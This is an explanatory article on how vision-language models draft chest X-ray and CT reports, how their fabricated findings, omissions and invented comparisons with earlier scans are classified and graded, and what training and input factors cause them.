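# Fabricated findings in AI-generated radiology reports and the role of preference tuning

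## What an AI-drafted radiology report is and how it is produced

A radiology report records what a medical scan shows and what it probably means. Radiologists, the physicians who specialise in reading these images, have long dictated the reports themselves. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, can now draft a report directly from the image. A radiologist then checks, edits and signs the draft.

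Most of the research on draft reports concerns chest X-rays. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) calls the chest X-ray the most common medical imaging study in the world. It is also comparatively simple, with one or two flat images, while a CT or MRI study can have hundreds. Applying results from chest X-rays to other kinds of scan requires separate evidence.

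### What a report contains and who acts on it

Hospitals lay out reports differently. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a format, and four of its elements matter for drafting. The indication is the reason for the scan, such as a cough with fever. The comparison lists any earlier scans the radiologist compared with the new one. The findings describe what is on the image, both normal and abnormal. The impression summarizes the findings, gives a diagnosis where possible, and suggests follow-up.

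A findings section differs from an ordinary image caption because much of it concerns things that are absent. *MAIRA-1* (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a central venous line, a tube that a doctor threads into a large vein near the heart. The report has to establish that the procedure did not cause a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse.

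The report's main reader is the clinician who ordered the scan. Clinicians use chest X-rays to look for heart and lung disease and to check the position of pacemakers, lines and tubes. Depending on the report, they may prescribe a drug, insert a drain, order another scan or send the patient home. For urgent findings such as a pneumothorax or a badly misplaced tube, the American College of Radiology advises radiologists to speed up delivery and considers a phone call or a conversation in person appropriate. Clinicians sometimes act on a preliminary report before the final one exists, which is why the College wants hospitals to archive both. Patients also read reports, and Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor did.

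Radiologists use more than the current image to write a report. At the Boston hospital that Johnson and colleagues describe, they also had a short text with the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier imaging, and their workstation could show old and new images side by side. A model that receives one X-ray and one line of text has much less information, yet it is trained on reports that radiologists wrote with access to all of this.

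### How drafting differs from other radiology software

Radiology departments already use software that searches images for particular abnormalities and shows the radiologist where they might be, but the radiologist still writes the report. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (September 2026) describes a current product that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

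Other software summarises findings that a radiologist has already dictated, usually as a proposed impression. DeepHealth also sells a reporting product that combines speech recognition with AI-generated impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). The same product brings in findings and measurements from image-reading AI, so one screen can mix several functions. A summary can distort what the radiologist dictated, but a person has already read the image.

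Drafting software writes the findings from the image. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, contrasts this with highlighting a spot for a radiologist to review and write up. Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that radiologists move from dictating the full report to checking and editing statements. None of the commercial chest X-ray drafting tools in her June 2026 article had authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though some practices were using them in research studies. Hospitals have also built their own tools. Physics World reported that a team at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois put a drafting model for X-rays into its live clinical workflow.

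The input also affects the software's legal status. Under the FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose is a medical device. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* notes that the agency separately treats software that works only from a radiologist's own findings and proposes a summary of them.

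### From image to text

For example, a patient in an emergency department becomes short of breath after a doctor places a central venous line on the right side of the neck. A technologist takes one frontal chest X-ray. The model receives that image and the indication, "shortness of breath after line placement", but no earlier scan.

MAIRA-1, a research model from Microsoft, shows what happens next. It has three components: an image encoder, an adapter and a language model.

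The software first shrinks the X-ray until its shorter side measures 518 pixels, then trims the longer side to match. The image encoder divides this square into 1,369 patches (37 rows of 37), each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what is in the patch and how it relates to the rest of the image. Hyland and colleagues used an encoder with 87 million adjustable values, or parameters, already trained on 838,000 chest X-rays. General-purpose encoders learn mostly from everyday photographs of distinct, nameable objects, whereas an abnormality on a chest X-ray may be a slight change in greyness behind a rib.

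The language model works with embeddings of words, so the adapter, a small neural network, converts each image embedding into the form the model takes as input. The converted embeddings go into the prompt alongside an instruction to describe the findings, given the indication. The language model then processes the 1,369 image embeddings and a few dozen text embeddings as a single sequence.

The language model in MAIRA-1 is Vicuna-7B, which has seven billion parameters and had learned from text only before this training. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one, and that token joins the sequence before the next step. If y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of a report, the probability of the whole report is a product:

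P(report | image, prompt) = P(y₁ | image, prompt) × P(y₂ | y₁, image, prompt) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, image, prompt)

After "small left pleural", for example, the token or tokens for "effusion" (fluid around the lung) will be very probable, partly because of the image and partly because of the three words already written. Hyland and colleagues let the model write up to 150 tokens, enough for a typical findings section.

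Later systems keep this design but vary the parts. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a much smaller model, in which an encoder makes 1,024 image embeddings of 384 numbers each and the adapter expands each one to the 768 numbers that the language model GPT-2 takes as input. Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, trained their encoder on about 840,000 X-rays without any reports, then froze it and trained only the adapter and the language model to write reports. According to *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), MAIRA-1's successor, MAIRA-2, can also take a side view, the comparison section, and an earlier image of the same patient with its report. These inputs give MAIRA-2 a basis for writing "unchanged", which MAIRA-1 lacks.

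### Training on paired images and reports

A model acquires the style and content of radiology reports through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example reports word by word. Each example pairs an image with the reference report, the one a radiologist wrote for the same study. Training software feeds the model the image, the prompt and the true report up to some point, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the next true token. The penalty, or loss, is the sum over all tokens:

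Loss = −[log P(y₁ | image, prompt) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, image, prompt)]

With natural logarithms, a true token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The loss does not account for medical importance, so the word "no" in front of "pneumothorax" is weighted the same as a choice between "seen" and "observed".

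Training a model to draft reports takes a great many existing ones, and most of the English-language reports researchers use come from two public collections. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. CheXpert Plus, from Stanford, holds 223,228 pairs of image and report from 187,711 studies of 64,725 patients (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). Both remain in use. *CCS* (2026) describes a drafting method whose developers trained on 162,955 records from MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert Plus, among other data.

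The reports in both collections were written for routine clinical care, not as training material, so they vary. Almost every CheXpert Plus report has an impression, but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a separate findings section. When a study contains several images, one report covers all of them, so a sentence may describe something that only the side view shows. Hyland and colleagues kept only findings sections and frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, which left 131,613 studies for training. They roughly doubled the text by having GPT-3.5, a general language model, paraphrase the reports.

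The reports also refer to earlier scans. One sample text in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) mentions a collection of air and fluid "previously seen". In *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (2024), a slide by two FDA scientists, Garcia and Badano, shows a prompt asking for a report on a chest X-ray beside a clinician's impression, which describes one abnormality as "unchanged" and another as showing "no change". A single image cannot show whether an abnormality has changed. Hyland and colleagues acknowledged in advance that MAIRA-1 would be prone to "hallucinated" references to prior studies.

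They stopped at SFT and thought that reward-based training would probably bring further gains. Preference tuning is one such stage. It makes preferred outputs more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, using either a numerical reward or pairs of reports for the same image, with one marked as better. Unlike SFT, which only supplies reports to copy, it can penalise a particular error in a report that the model itself might write.

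### One draft and its errors

Suppose a model writes these findings for the patient with the new central line (the case is an illustration, not a real record):

*Right central venous line with its tip in the superior vena cava. Heart size is normal. Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. Patchy opacity at the right lung base, suspicious for pneumonia.*

The draft is fluent, and a reader who hasn't seen the X-ray would have no reason to doubt it. The table compares the draft with what the X-ray shows.

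| Area | What the image shows | What the draft contains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central line | Tip in the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart | The same | None |
| Heart | Normal size | The same | None |
| Left pleural space | Small effusion | Small effusion, "unchanged" | Invented comparison |
| Right lung base | Clear lung | Patchy opacity, suspicious for pneumonia | Fabricated finding |
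| Top of the right lung | Small pneumothorax | Nothing | Omitted finding |

A fabricated finding is a statement in a draft that the image and the supplied patient information do not support. In this example, it is the opacity, a whitish area that can be a sign of infection. If a doctor believes the draft, they may start antibiotics for a pneumonia the patient does not have.

An omitted finding is a reportable abnormality that is visible in the image but missing from the draft. Here, the draft omits the pneumothorax, which is the likely explanation for the patient's breathlessness and the most urgent finding on the X-ray. Omissions are hard to check for because the radiologist has to find the abnormality on the image without any prompt from the text. If the draft had included the words "no pneumothorax", it would have both omitted the abnormality and made an unsupported statement about it.

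An invented comparison is a fabricated statement that refers to an earlier scan the model never received. The effusion in the example is real, and only the word "unchanged" is unsupported. It might be true, if the hospital's archive holds an old X-ray with the same effusion, but the model had no access to one. A doctor who reads "unchanged" will take the effusion for an old problem and may not look for a new cause.

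## Error categories: from radiologists' mistakes to machine drafts

Radiologists classified their own mistakes long before software could draft a report, mostly by cause, such as inattention or an incomplete patient history. Researchers who evaluate machine drafts usually classify errors by result, comparing the draft with a reference report and counting the differences. Both approaches cover abnormalities that a report leaves out. They differ most on statements with no basis in the image, for which the radiologists' schemes have no proper category.

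### How radiologists classify their own errors

The broadest division is between perceptual and interpretive errors. A radiologist makes a perceptual error by failing to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, and an interpretive (or cognitive) error by noticing it but misjudging what it means. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) attributes 60–80% of errors to perception and 20–40% to interpretation. Brady uses "error" only when the correct answer is beyond dispute, and calls a reasonable difference of opinion a "discrepancy". Such differences are common. In a 1999 study by Robinson that Brady cites, two observers had major disagreements on 5–9% of emergency X-rays. A reference report is one qualified opinion, so a draft that differs from it is not always wrong.

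Renfrew and colleagues (1992) used a more detailed scheme to classify 182 cases from a US university hospital's problem case conferences, where doctors review cases that went wrong. Brady reports that the most common errors were missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning, followed by complacency, lack of knowledge and poor communication.

Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, expanded this scheme to twelve types, and theirs is now the most widely used. Their cases came from a US Army medical centre. According to Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010, all with delayed diagnoses, and found 1,269 errors, about two per case. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that 54% of the cases were X-rays, 31% CT and 11% MRI. Only nine were ultrasound examinations,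 too few to say much about ultrasound errors.

Later reviews quote the results in two ways that are easy to confuse. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) gives each type as a share of all errors. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of cases in which each type occurred. Those figures add up to almost 200% because most cases involved more than one error.

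| Type | What went wrong | Share of errors | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist missed a visible abnormality | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist recognised a finding as abnormal but gave it the wrong cause | 9% | 17% |
| Location | The radiologist missed an abnormality outside the area of interest, often at the edge of the image | 7% | 14% |
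| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too heavily on an earlier report | 6% | 12% |
| Prior examination | The radiologist did not consult earlier scans or reports | 5% | 11% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist saw the finding but did not know enough to interpret it | 3% | 6% |
| Technique | The limits of the examination hid the abnormality | 2% | 4% |
| History | The patient's history was wrong or incomplete, and the radiologist missed the finding | 2% | 3% |
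| Complacency (over-reading) | The radiologist gave a finding too much weight or the wrong cause | 1% | 2% |
| Complication | A procedure harmed the patient | Under 1% | 1% |
| Poor communication | A correct interpretation did not reach the clinician | Under 1% | About 0% |

On these figures, under-reading is about 40 times as common as over-reading. Satisfaction of search and location errors also end in a missed abnormality, and including them raises the share of missed findings to 71% of all errors. The figure for over-reading is less certain because the definitions overlap. Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology* also lists faulty reasoning as a form of over-reading. Even if every case of faulty reasoning were included, over-reading would account for only about 10% of errors.

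Much of this gap comes from how Kim and Mansfield chose their cases. They started from delayed diagnoses, which left out healthy patients whose radiologists reported a disease. Over-reading could enter the data only when it accompanied a miss or helped to cause one. Researchers who look for false alarms directly find many. Brady, for example, cites a false-positive rate of up to 61% for screening mammography. The 2014 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists report disease that isn't there.

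### Six categories for drafts

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, set causes aside. Their scheme compares a candidate report with the reference report and sorts the differences into six categories:

1. False finding: the candidate describes a finding that the reference does not.
2. Omitted finding: the candidate leaves out a finding that the reference describes.
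3. Wrong location: both describe the finding, but the candidate puts it in the wrong place.
4. Wrong severity: the candidate makes the finding larger or smaller, or more or less serious, than the reference does.
5. Comparison absent from the reference: the candidate refers to an earlier study and the reference does not.
6. Omitted comparison: the candidate leaves out a change since an earlier study.

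Six board-certified radiologists applied the scheme to 50 chest X-ray studies drawn at random from MIMIC-CXR. For each study, they saw the reference report with four candidate reports below it, in random order and without their sources. In each category, they counted clinically significant errors, which would probably change how the patient is managed, separately from insignificant ones. Each radiologist assessed all 200 candidates, so the dataset holds 1,200 assessments.

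No model wrote the candidate reports in ReXVal, although the dataset's description calls them "generated". Yu and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR for real reports on other patients and picked those that scored closest to the reference on four automatic measures. The candidates were therefore similar enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint individual errors, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the dataset may not represent drafts that differ a lot from the reference. The errors in it are sentences that were true of another patient. *ReXErr* (2024) argues that models make a different mix of errors from clinicians and that these need their own analysis, which retrieved reports cannot provide.

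The six radiologists agreed well. *LLM-RadJudge* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared each of them with the other five using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The six scored between 0.74 and 0.82. However, two radiologists can count the same number of errors while objecting to different sentences. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) also found that error counts in ReXVal rise with report length, with a tau of 0.55, so some of the agreement may only reflect that longer reports contain more to get wrong.

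Agreement was much weaker on real drafts. Schwartz and colleagues had two board-certified radiologists mark false and omitted findings in 100 drafts, half from MAIRA-2 and half from another research model, LLaVA-Rad. They then took pairs of drafts in which one reader had counted more errors in one draft than the other, and checked whether the second reader ranked them the same way. Counting a tie as half, the second reader did so for 63–66% of pairs for omissions and 58–71% for false findings, depending on which reader served as the standard, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

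One of their cases suggests why. The radiologist's report described thickening at the base of the right lung that "may be due to a small pleural effusion". MAIRA-2's draft did not mention an effusion, and one reader marked this as an omission. Another careful reader might not count it, because the radiologist only suspected an effusion. The draft also described a chest tube that had been removed, the after-effects of radiation treatment and an earlier PET-CT scan, none of which appears in the radiologist's report.

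### Where the two schemes match

The table starts from the six categories for drafts and gives the nearest type from the radiologists' scheme.

| Category for drafts | Nearest type of radiologist error | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | Complacency (over-reading) | Partly: over-reading begins with something the radiologist saw |
| Omitted finding | Under-reading, satisfaction of search, location | Well for the result, but the last two types also specify a cause |
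| Wrong location | None | The "location" type concerns abnormalities that the radiologist missed altogether |
| Wrong severity | Complacency (over-reading) | Partly: it covers exaggeration but not understatement |
| Comparison absent from the reference | None | The types concern the misuse or neglect of earlier scans that exist |
| Omitted comparison | Prior examination | Only if the model received the earlier scan |

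Under-reading is the category of radiologist error that applies best to machine drafts. It means only that an abnormality is visible and the report does not mention it, which can be true whether a person or a model wrote the report. The location category also applies, as a description of where the missed abnormality was. Anyone can check the images to see whether a model's omissions cluster at the edges.

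*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) explains satisfaction of search as ending the search too soon after finding one abnormality. This category does not carry over to machine drafts because it describes a person searching. MAIRA-1's language model receives the whole image before it starts writing, so it cannot end a search early. Its drafts might still omit a second abnormality more often when the first is obvious, but that would need a different explanation. Lack of knowledge and complacency do not carry over either, since they refer to a person's training and state of mind. Satisfaction of report could apply to MAIRA-2 when its input includes an earlier report, but not to a model that receives only the current image.

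The radiologists' scheme barely covers text with no basis in the image. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* defines over-reading as noticing an abnormality and giving it more clinical value than it deserves. A radiologist who mistakes overlapping blood vessels for pneumonia has seen a real shadow, which a colleague can look at and interpret differently, whereas a model can describe an opacity where the lung is clear. Human reports also contain some baseless text, for example when speech-recognition software transcribes a word incorrectly. But Brady notes that neither Renfrew and colleagues nor Kim and Mansfield identified poorly written reports as a source of error.

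The six categories do count such statements, but they judge them against another report. If the reference radiologist overlooked a small nodule and the draft mentions it, that true statement counts as a false finding. Schwartz and colleagues point out that if both reports leave the nodule out, no omission is recorded.

Invented comparisons are even harder to identify. Suppose the radiologist looked at last month's X-ray and wrote "unchanged", and a model that never received that X-ray also wrote "unchanged". The draft matches the reference, so the evaluator counts no error. A more careful model that made no comparison could be marked down for omitting one if the reference described a change. To identify an invented comparison, an evaluator has to know what the model received as input, which the reference report doesn't show.

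*MedVAL-Bench*, a set of medical texts with errors marked by physicians, has a "fabricated claim" category for claims absent from the source text. Physicians can apply it to the benchmark's tasks, such as turning a written report into an impression, because the model's whole input is text they can read. Checking a draft written from an image for such claims requires looking at the image.

### Grading errors by harm

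Sorting errors only into significant and insignificant puts a missed rib fracture and a missed collapsed lung in the same class. *ReEvalMed* (2025) adds that ReXVal records only error counts, not the radiologists' reasons, so the data don't show why they judged an error significant.

*ReFiSco*, a dataset of 60 chest X-ray studies, already used a finer scale. Radiologists corrected reports line by line and rated each correction. *FineRadScore* (2024) describes the scale's five levels, which run from "no error" through "not actionable", "actionable nonurgent" and "urgent" to "emergent".

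Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, went further and wrote guidelines for the grades with the help of cardiothoracic radiologists. They grade each abnormal finding, whether the draft fabricated it or left it out:

- Urgent findings need immediate treatment or threaten life, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest.
- Actionable but non-urgent findings change the patient's care, such as a lung nodule or a moderate effusion.
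- Non-actionable findings have little effect on care but are worth recording, such as a correctly placed tube.
- Expected or benign findings have no effect on care, such as age-related wear in the spine.

The grade depends on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old but may call for action in a 25-year-old. The grades also serve as weights in an automatic score. An urgent finding counts twice as much as an actionable non-urgent one, and expected findings have zero weight.

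When a draft and the reference describe the same finding, CRIMSON checks eight details: location, severity, appearance, measurements, certainty, comparison with earlier scans, and whether the draft reads too much or too little into the finding. The last two cover interpretive errors, which have no category of their own in Yu and colleagues' scheme. CRIMSON rates each mistake as either significant, such as putting a finding in the wrong lung, or negligible, such as writing "tiny" instead of "small". A measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one.

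Written rules make grades more consistent, but radiologists can still differ about how dangerous a draft is. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted generated chest X-ray reports by risk. Their agreement was 0.45 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They also treated the omission of a clinically important device as a potential risk, while CRIMSON grades a correctly placed device as non-actionable. Both positions are reasonable, since a correctly placed tube needs no treatment, but the next radiologist may want to know it was there.

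### The example draft under both schemes

The draft for the patient with the new central line had three errors: an omitted pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, a fabricated opacity and an invented comparison ("unchanged").

Yu and colleagues would classify the missing pneumothorax as an omitted finding, and Kim and Mansfield would classify it as under-reading. If a radiologist had written the report, the error might also be satisfaction of search, because the report mentions an effusion, or a location error, because the top of the lung is near the edge of the image. A reader can't settle any of this from the draft alone. CRIMSON's guidelines would probably class the pneumothorax as urgent in a patient who is short of breath after a line placement.

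The opacity is a false finding, and probably actionable but non-urgent. The closest human error is over-reading, but that requires a real shadow on the image, and here there was none. "Unchanged" has no human counterpart either, and under the six categories it is an error only if the reference report makes no such comparison. Under CRIMSON, the effusion would count as a correct finding with a mistaken detail, which would be significant if it could alter treatment.

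Fabrications and omissions harm patients in different ways. A fabricated finding leads to unnecessary action, such as antibiotics or a CT scan that exposes the patient to radiation. That action can also reveal the error, since a CT scan of the supposed pneumonia would show clear lung. When a finding is omitted, no one acts on it, and the abnormality may go untreated until the patient gets worse or someone looks at the chest again, and even that person may miss it. In Kim and Mansfield's cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 of 656 (30%), AuntMinnie reported. Missed findings also account for about two-thirds of legal claims against radiologists, according to Pesapane and colleagues.

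CRIMSON gives a fabricated finding the same weight as an omitted one of the same grade. This is reasonable for scoring, but it treats errors as separate when they can make each other worse. In the example, the fabricated pneumonia would explain the patient's shortness of breath, so the doctor would have less reason to look for the pneumothorax.

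## Why models write findings the image does not show, and leave out ones it does

All three errors in the example draft can arise during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning. The model learns to imitate reports by radiologists who had more information than it receives and who wrote largely in routine phrases about normal anatomy. It also works from a shrunken copy of the image. The evidence is strongest for invented comparisons, because researchers have changed the training data and the inputs and measured the effects.

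### Reports that refer to things the model cannot see

When a radiologist compares a new X-ray with last month's and writes "unchanged", SFT trains the model to predict that word from the new X-ray alone. Because the word is common, giving it a high probability lowers the loss even though the image cannot confirm it. The model then writes "unchanged" for other patients. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes models doing this even for patients with no previous scan.

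*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "again", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. This somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons with earlier exams, because the most frequent keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

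They then tried removing the comparisons from the training text. They edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a small language model, GILBERT, to label each word "keep" or "remove". Running GILBERT on the whole collection cut the number of keywords from 259,376 to 82,074. They retrained a drafting system on the edited reports. This system selects existing reports or sentences that match the image instead of writing new ones.

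The retrained system's best score on a measure of how much medical content a draft shares with the reference report rose slightly, from 0.108 to 0.111. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, because a radiologist and two medical students had removed comparisons from the test reports too. A system that no longer produced "unchanged" would match those reports more closely. Deleting words also loses information. "Heart size is stable" doesn't show whether the heart is enlarged, so the human editors had to replace it with a description of the heart's current state. GILBERT could only delete, and it left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes a later attempt to suppress the same phrases with preference tuning.

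One way to reduce fabrications is to give the model the information the radiologist had, as Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues did in *MAIRA-2* (2024). To test the effect, they took 2,181 MIMIC-CXR studies of patients with an earlier scan and withheld that scan, its report and the comparison section, so any comparison in the drafts was invented. A version of the model trained without these inputs made comparisons in 75.8% of its drafts, while the version trained with them did so in 38.6%. When the researchers withheld the side view and the technique section, which describes the views taken, the two versions mentioned a side view in 36.1% and 5.1% of drafts, respectively.

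Training with the earlier scan therefore halves the rate of invented comparisons, but more than a third of drafts still contained one. The comparison section seems to prompt the model to write comparisons. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier scan and report but left that section in, the rate rose to 72.9%. A hospital whose software sent the comparison section but failed to retrieve the earlier scan could expect invented comparisons in most drafts.

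Newer models, including the one in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), also take earlier scans as input, but the draft may not reflect them. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) describes a model that drafts follow-up reports from two scans and the earlier report. It scored 0.236 for describing what had changed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the earlier report but no scans, the score was still 0.158.

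### Wording that is predictable without the image

Radiology reports reuse the same phrases in much the same order. After "heart size is normal", a sentence about clear lungs is likely, whatever the X-ray shows. As a draft gets longer, the next word becomes easier to predict from the text alone.

Cheng and Subramanian (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation* by giving a model varying amounts of report text with either the real image or a blank one. According to the summary in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the real image helped less and less as the text grew longer. Statements near the end of a draft may therefore depend more on the earlier sentences than on the X-ray, and an early fabrication could lead to others.

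Other researchers have removed or swapped the image, usually with yes-or-no questions because the answers are easy to score. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 questions about chest X-rays to five VLMs and two language models that received only the text. They then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that read both X-rays correctly would change every answer.

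None of the five models came close to changing every answer that became wrong when the X-ray was swapped for another patient's. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the new patient's finding differed and 14% when it was the same, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B) changed 48–54% when the finding differed and 22–26% when it was the same. These three clearly use the image, but they kept about half of the answers that the swap made wrong. In some of those cases, they may have misread the second X-ray rather than failed to use it.

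One of the text-only models answered 55% of all the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the VLMs. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Models are less likely to confirm findings from an obviously wrong image than from a plausible one. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the image with a photograph of a cat, the three models that use the image never confirmed a finding, and Gemma usually declined to answer "because there is no chest".

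A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is relying on the image. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) averages results over 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell from 76% with the right image to 54–56% with no image, a black image or a random one. With these changes, the models kept their original answer in 57–62% of cases, only modestly more than the about half expected if the yes-or-no answers were unrelated. But their average confidence was 0.90 with a random image and 0.87 with the right one.

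Models can also describe an image they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that were not attached. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. In a separate test, Gemini-3-Pro was asked 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, and its answers leaned towards disease. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on the held-out questions without seeing any images, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

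Answering a question differs from drafting a report because the question names the finding to look for. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors in model-drafted reports with those in a fixed report that listed only normal findings and was used for every patient. A model beats the fixed report only if it adds more correct significant findings than unsupported ones.

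Corbière and colleagues ran ten chest X-ray models on three datasets, and only 6 of the 30 combinations did significantly better than the template. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model averaged 2.08 clinically significant errors per report, against 2.53 for the template. On CT scans of the chest and abdomen, 38 of 41 combinations did significantly worse than the template. One CT model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (surgical removal of the uterus) in 84% of the studies in one dataset, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. The errors were counted by a language model that tends to overrate their importance. Radiologists checked 100 of the errors it rated significant and agreed with it on 75.

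### Rare findings among normal phrases

The SFT loss gives a model little reason to learn to recognise a rare abnormality. Suppose that 2% of training reports describe a pneumothorax and the other 98% contain the words "no pneumothorax". A model that has learned only these frequencies, and makes no use of the image, gives the true wording a probability of 0.98 in most reports and 0.02 in the rest. Its average loss on this point is:

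−(0.98 × log 0.98 + 0.02 × log 0.02) ≈ 0.10

Perfect recognition of pneumothorax would reduce the training loss by only 0.10 per report, out of a total that covers every token in the text. Word selection makes the problem worse. If the image raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 2% to 40%, software that always picks the most probable wording will still write "no pneumothorax".

Results from MAIRA-1 in 2023 fit this account. Hyland and colleagues found that its drafts included 44% of lung opacities, which appeared in 38% of the test reports, but only 14–16% of lung lesions, consolidations and pneumonias, which each appeared in 5–6%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because reports with no abnormal findings were also rare (6%), and the model's drafts matched 49% of those. Normal phrases are common even in reports that describe disease, so the model saw many examples of them in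 training.

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found a similar imbalance in six models, most of them general-purpose, tested on 856 images from MIMIC-CXR. The models omitted 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraces. The findings they fabricated most often were lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, which were also the most common findings in the sample. But only 18 of the images showed a definite fracture and 21 a definite pneumothorax. Both can be subtle on an X-ray, so models might miss them even if they were common.

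General-purpose models aren't always biased towards normal reports. In the same tests, 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's responses to normal X-rays contained an error. One of the three prompts asked for a list of possible diagnoses, which could lead a model to name diseases even when the image is normal.

On CT, the tendency towards normal wording can affect the whole report, so that the draft stays close to a generic normal report whatever the scan shows. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) calls this "template collapse". Corbière and colleagues found that the best CT model conveyed only 38% of the significant findings in the reference reports, while the best chest X-ray models conveyed about half or more on two of the datasets.

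### Small findings in a shrunken image

MAIRA-2, like MAIRA-1, works from an image of 518 by 518 pixels. The shorter side of a standard chest X-ray is about 35 cm, so each pixel covers roughly 0.7 mm. A 4 mm nodule is then about six pixels wide, less than half the width of one of the model's 14-pixel patches. Radiologists recognise many pneumothoraces by the edge of the partly collapsed lung, which can be a line no wider than a pixel.

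Models are also imprecise about where findings are. MAIRA-2 can draw a box around each finding it describes. On a test set of 1,231 studies from US hospitals, 69% of the boxes for correctly described findings were in the right place. When Bannur and colleagues included incorrect descriptions, only 34% of the sentences with boxes were both true and matched to a correctly placed box. The standard was lenient, since a box counted as correctly placed if at least half of it lay within the areas human annotators had marked. In one example, a radiologist found that MAIRA-2 had drawn a large box around a small amount of fluid visible only as a single line.

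Yang and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they connect each statement to the right parts of the chest. An older model that describes the chest region by region scored 0.19, and their own model, designed to make these connections, scored 0.45.

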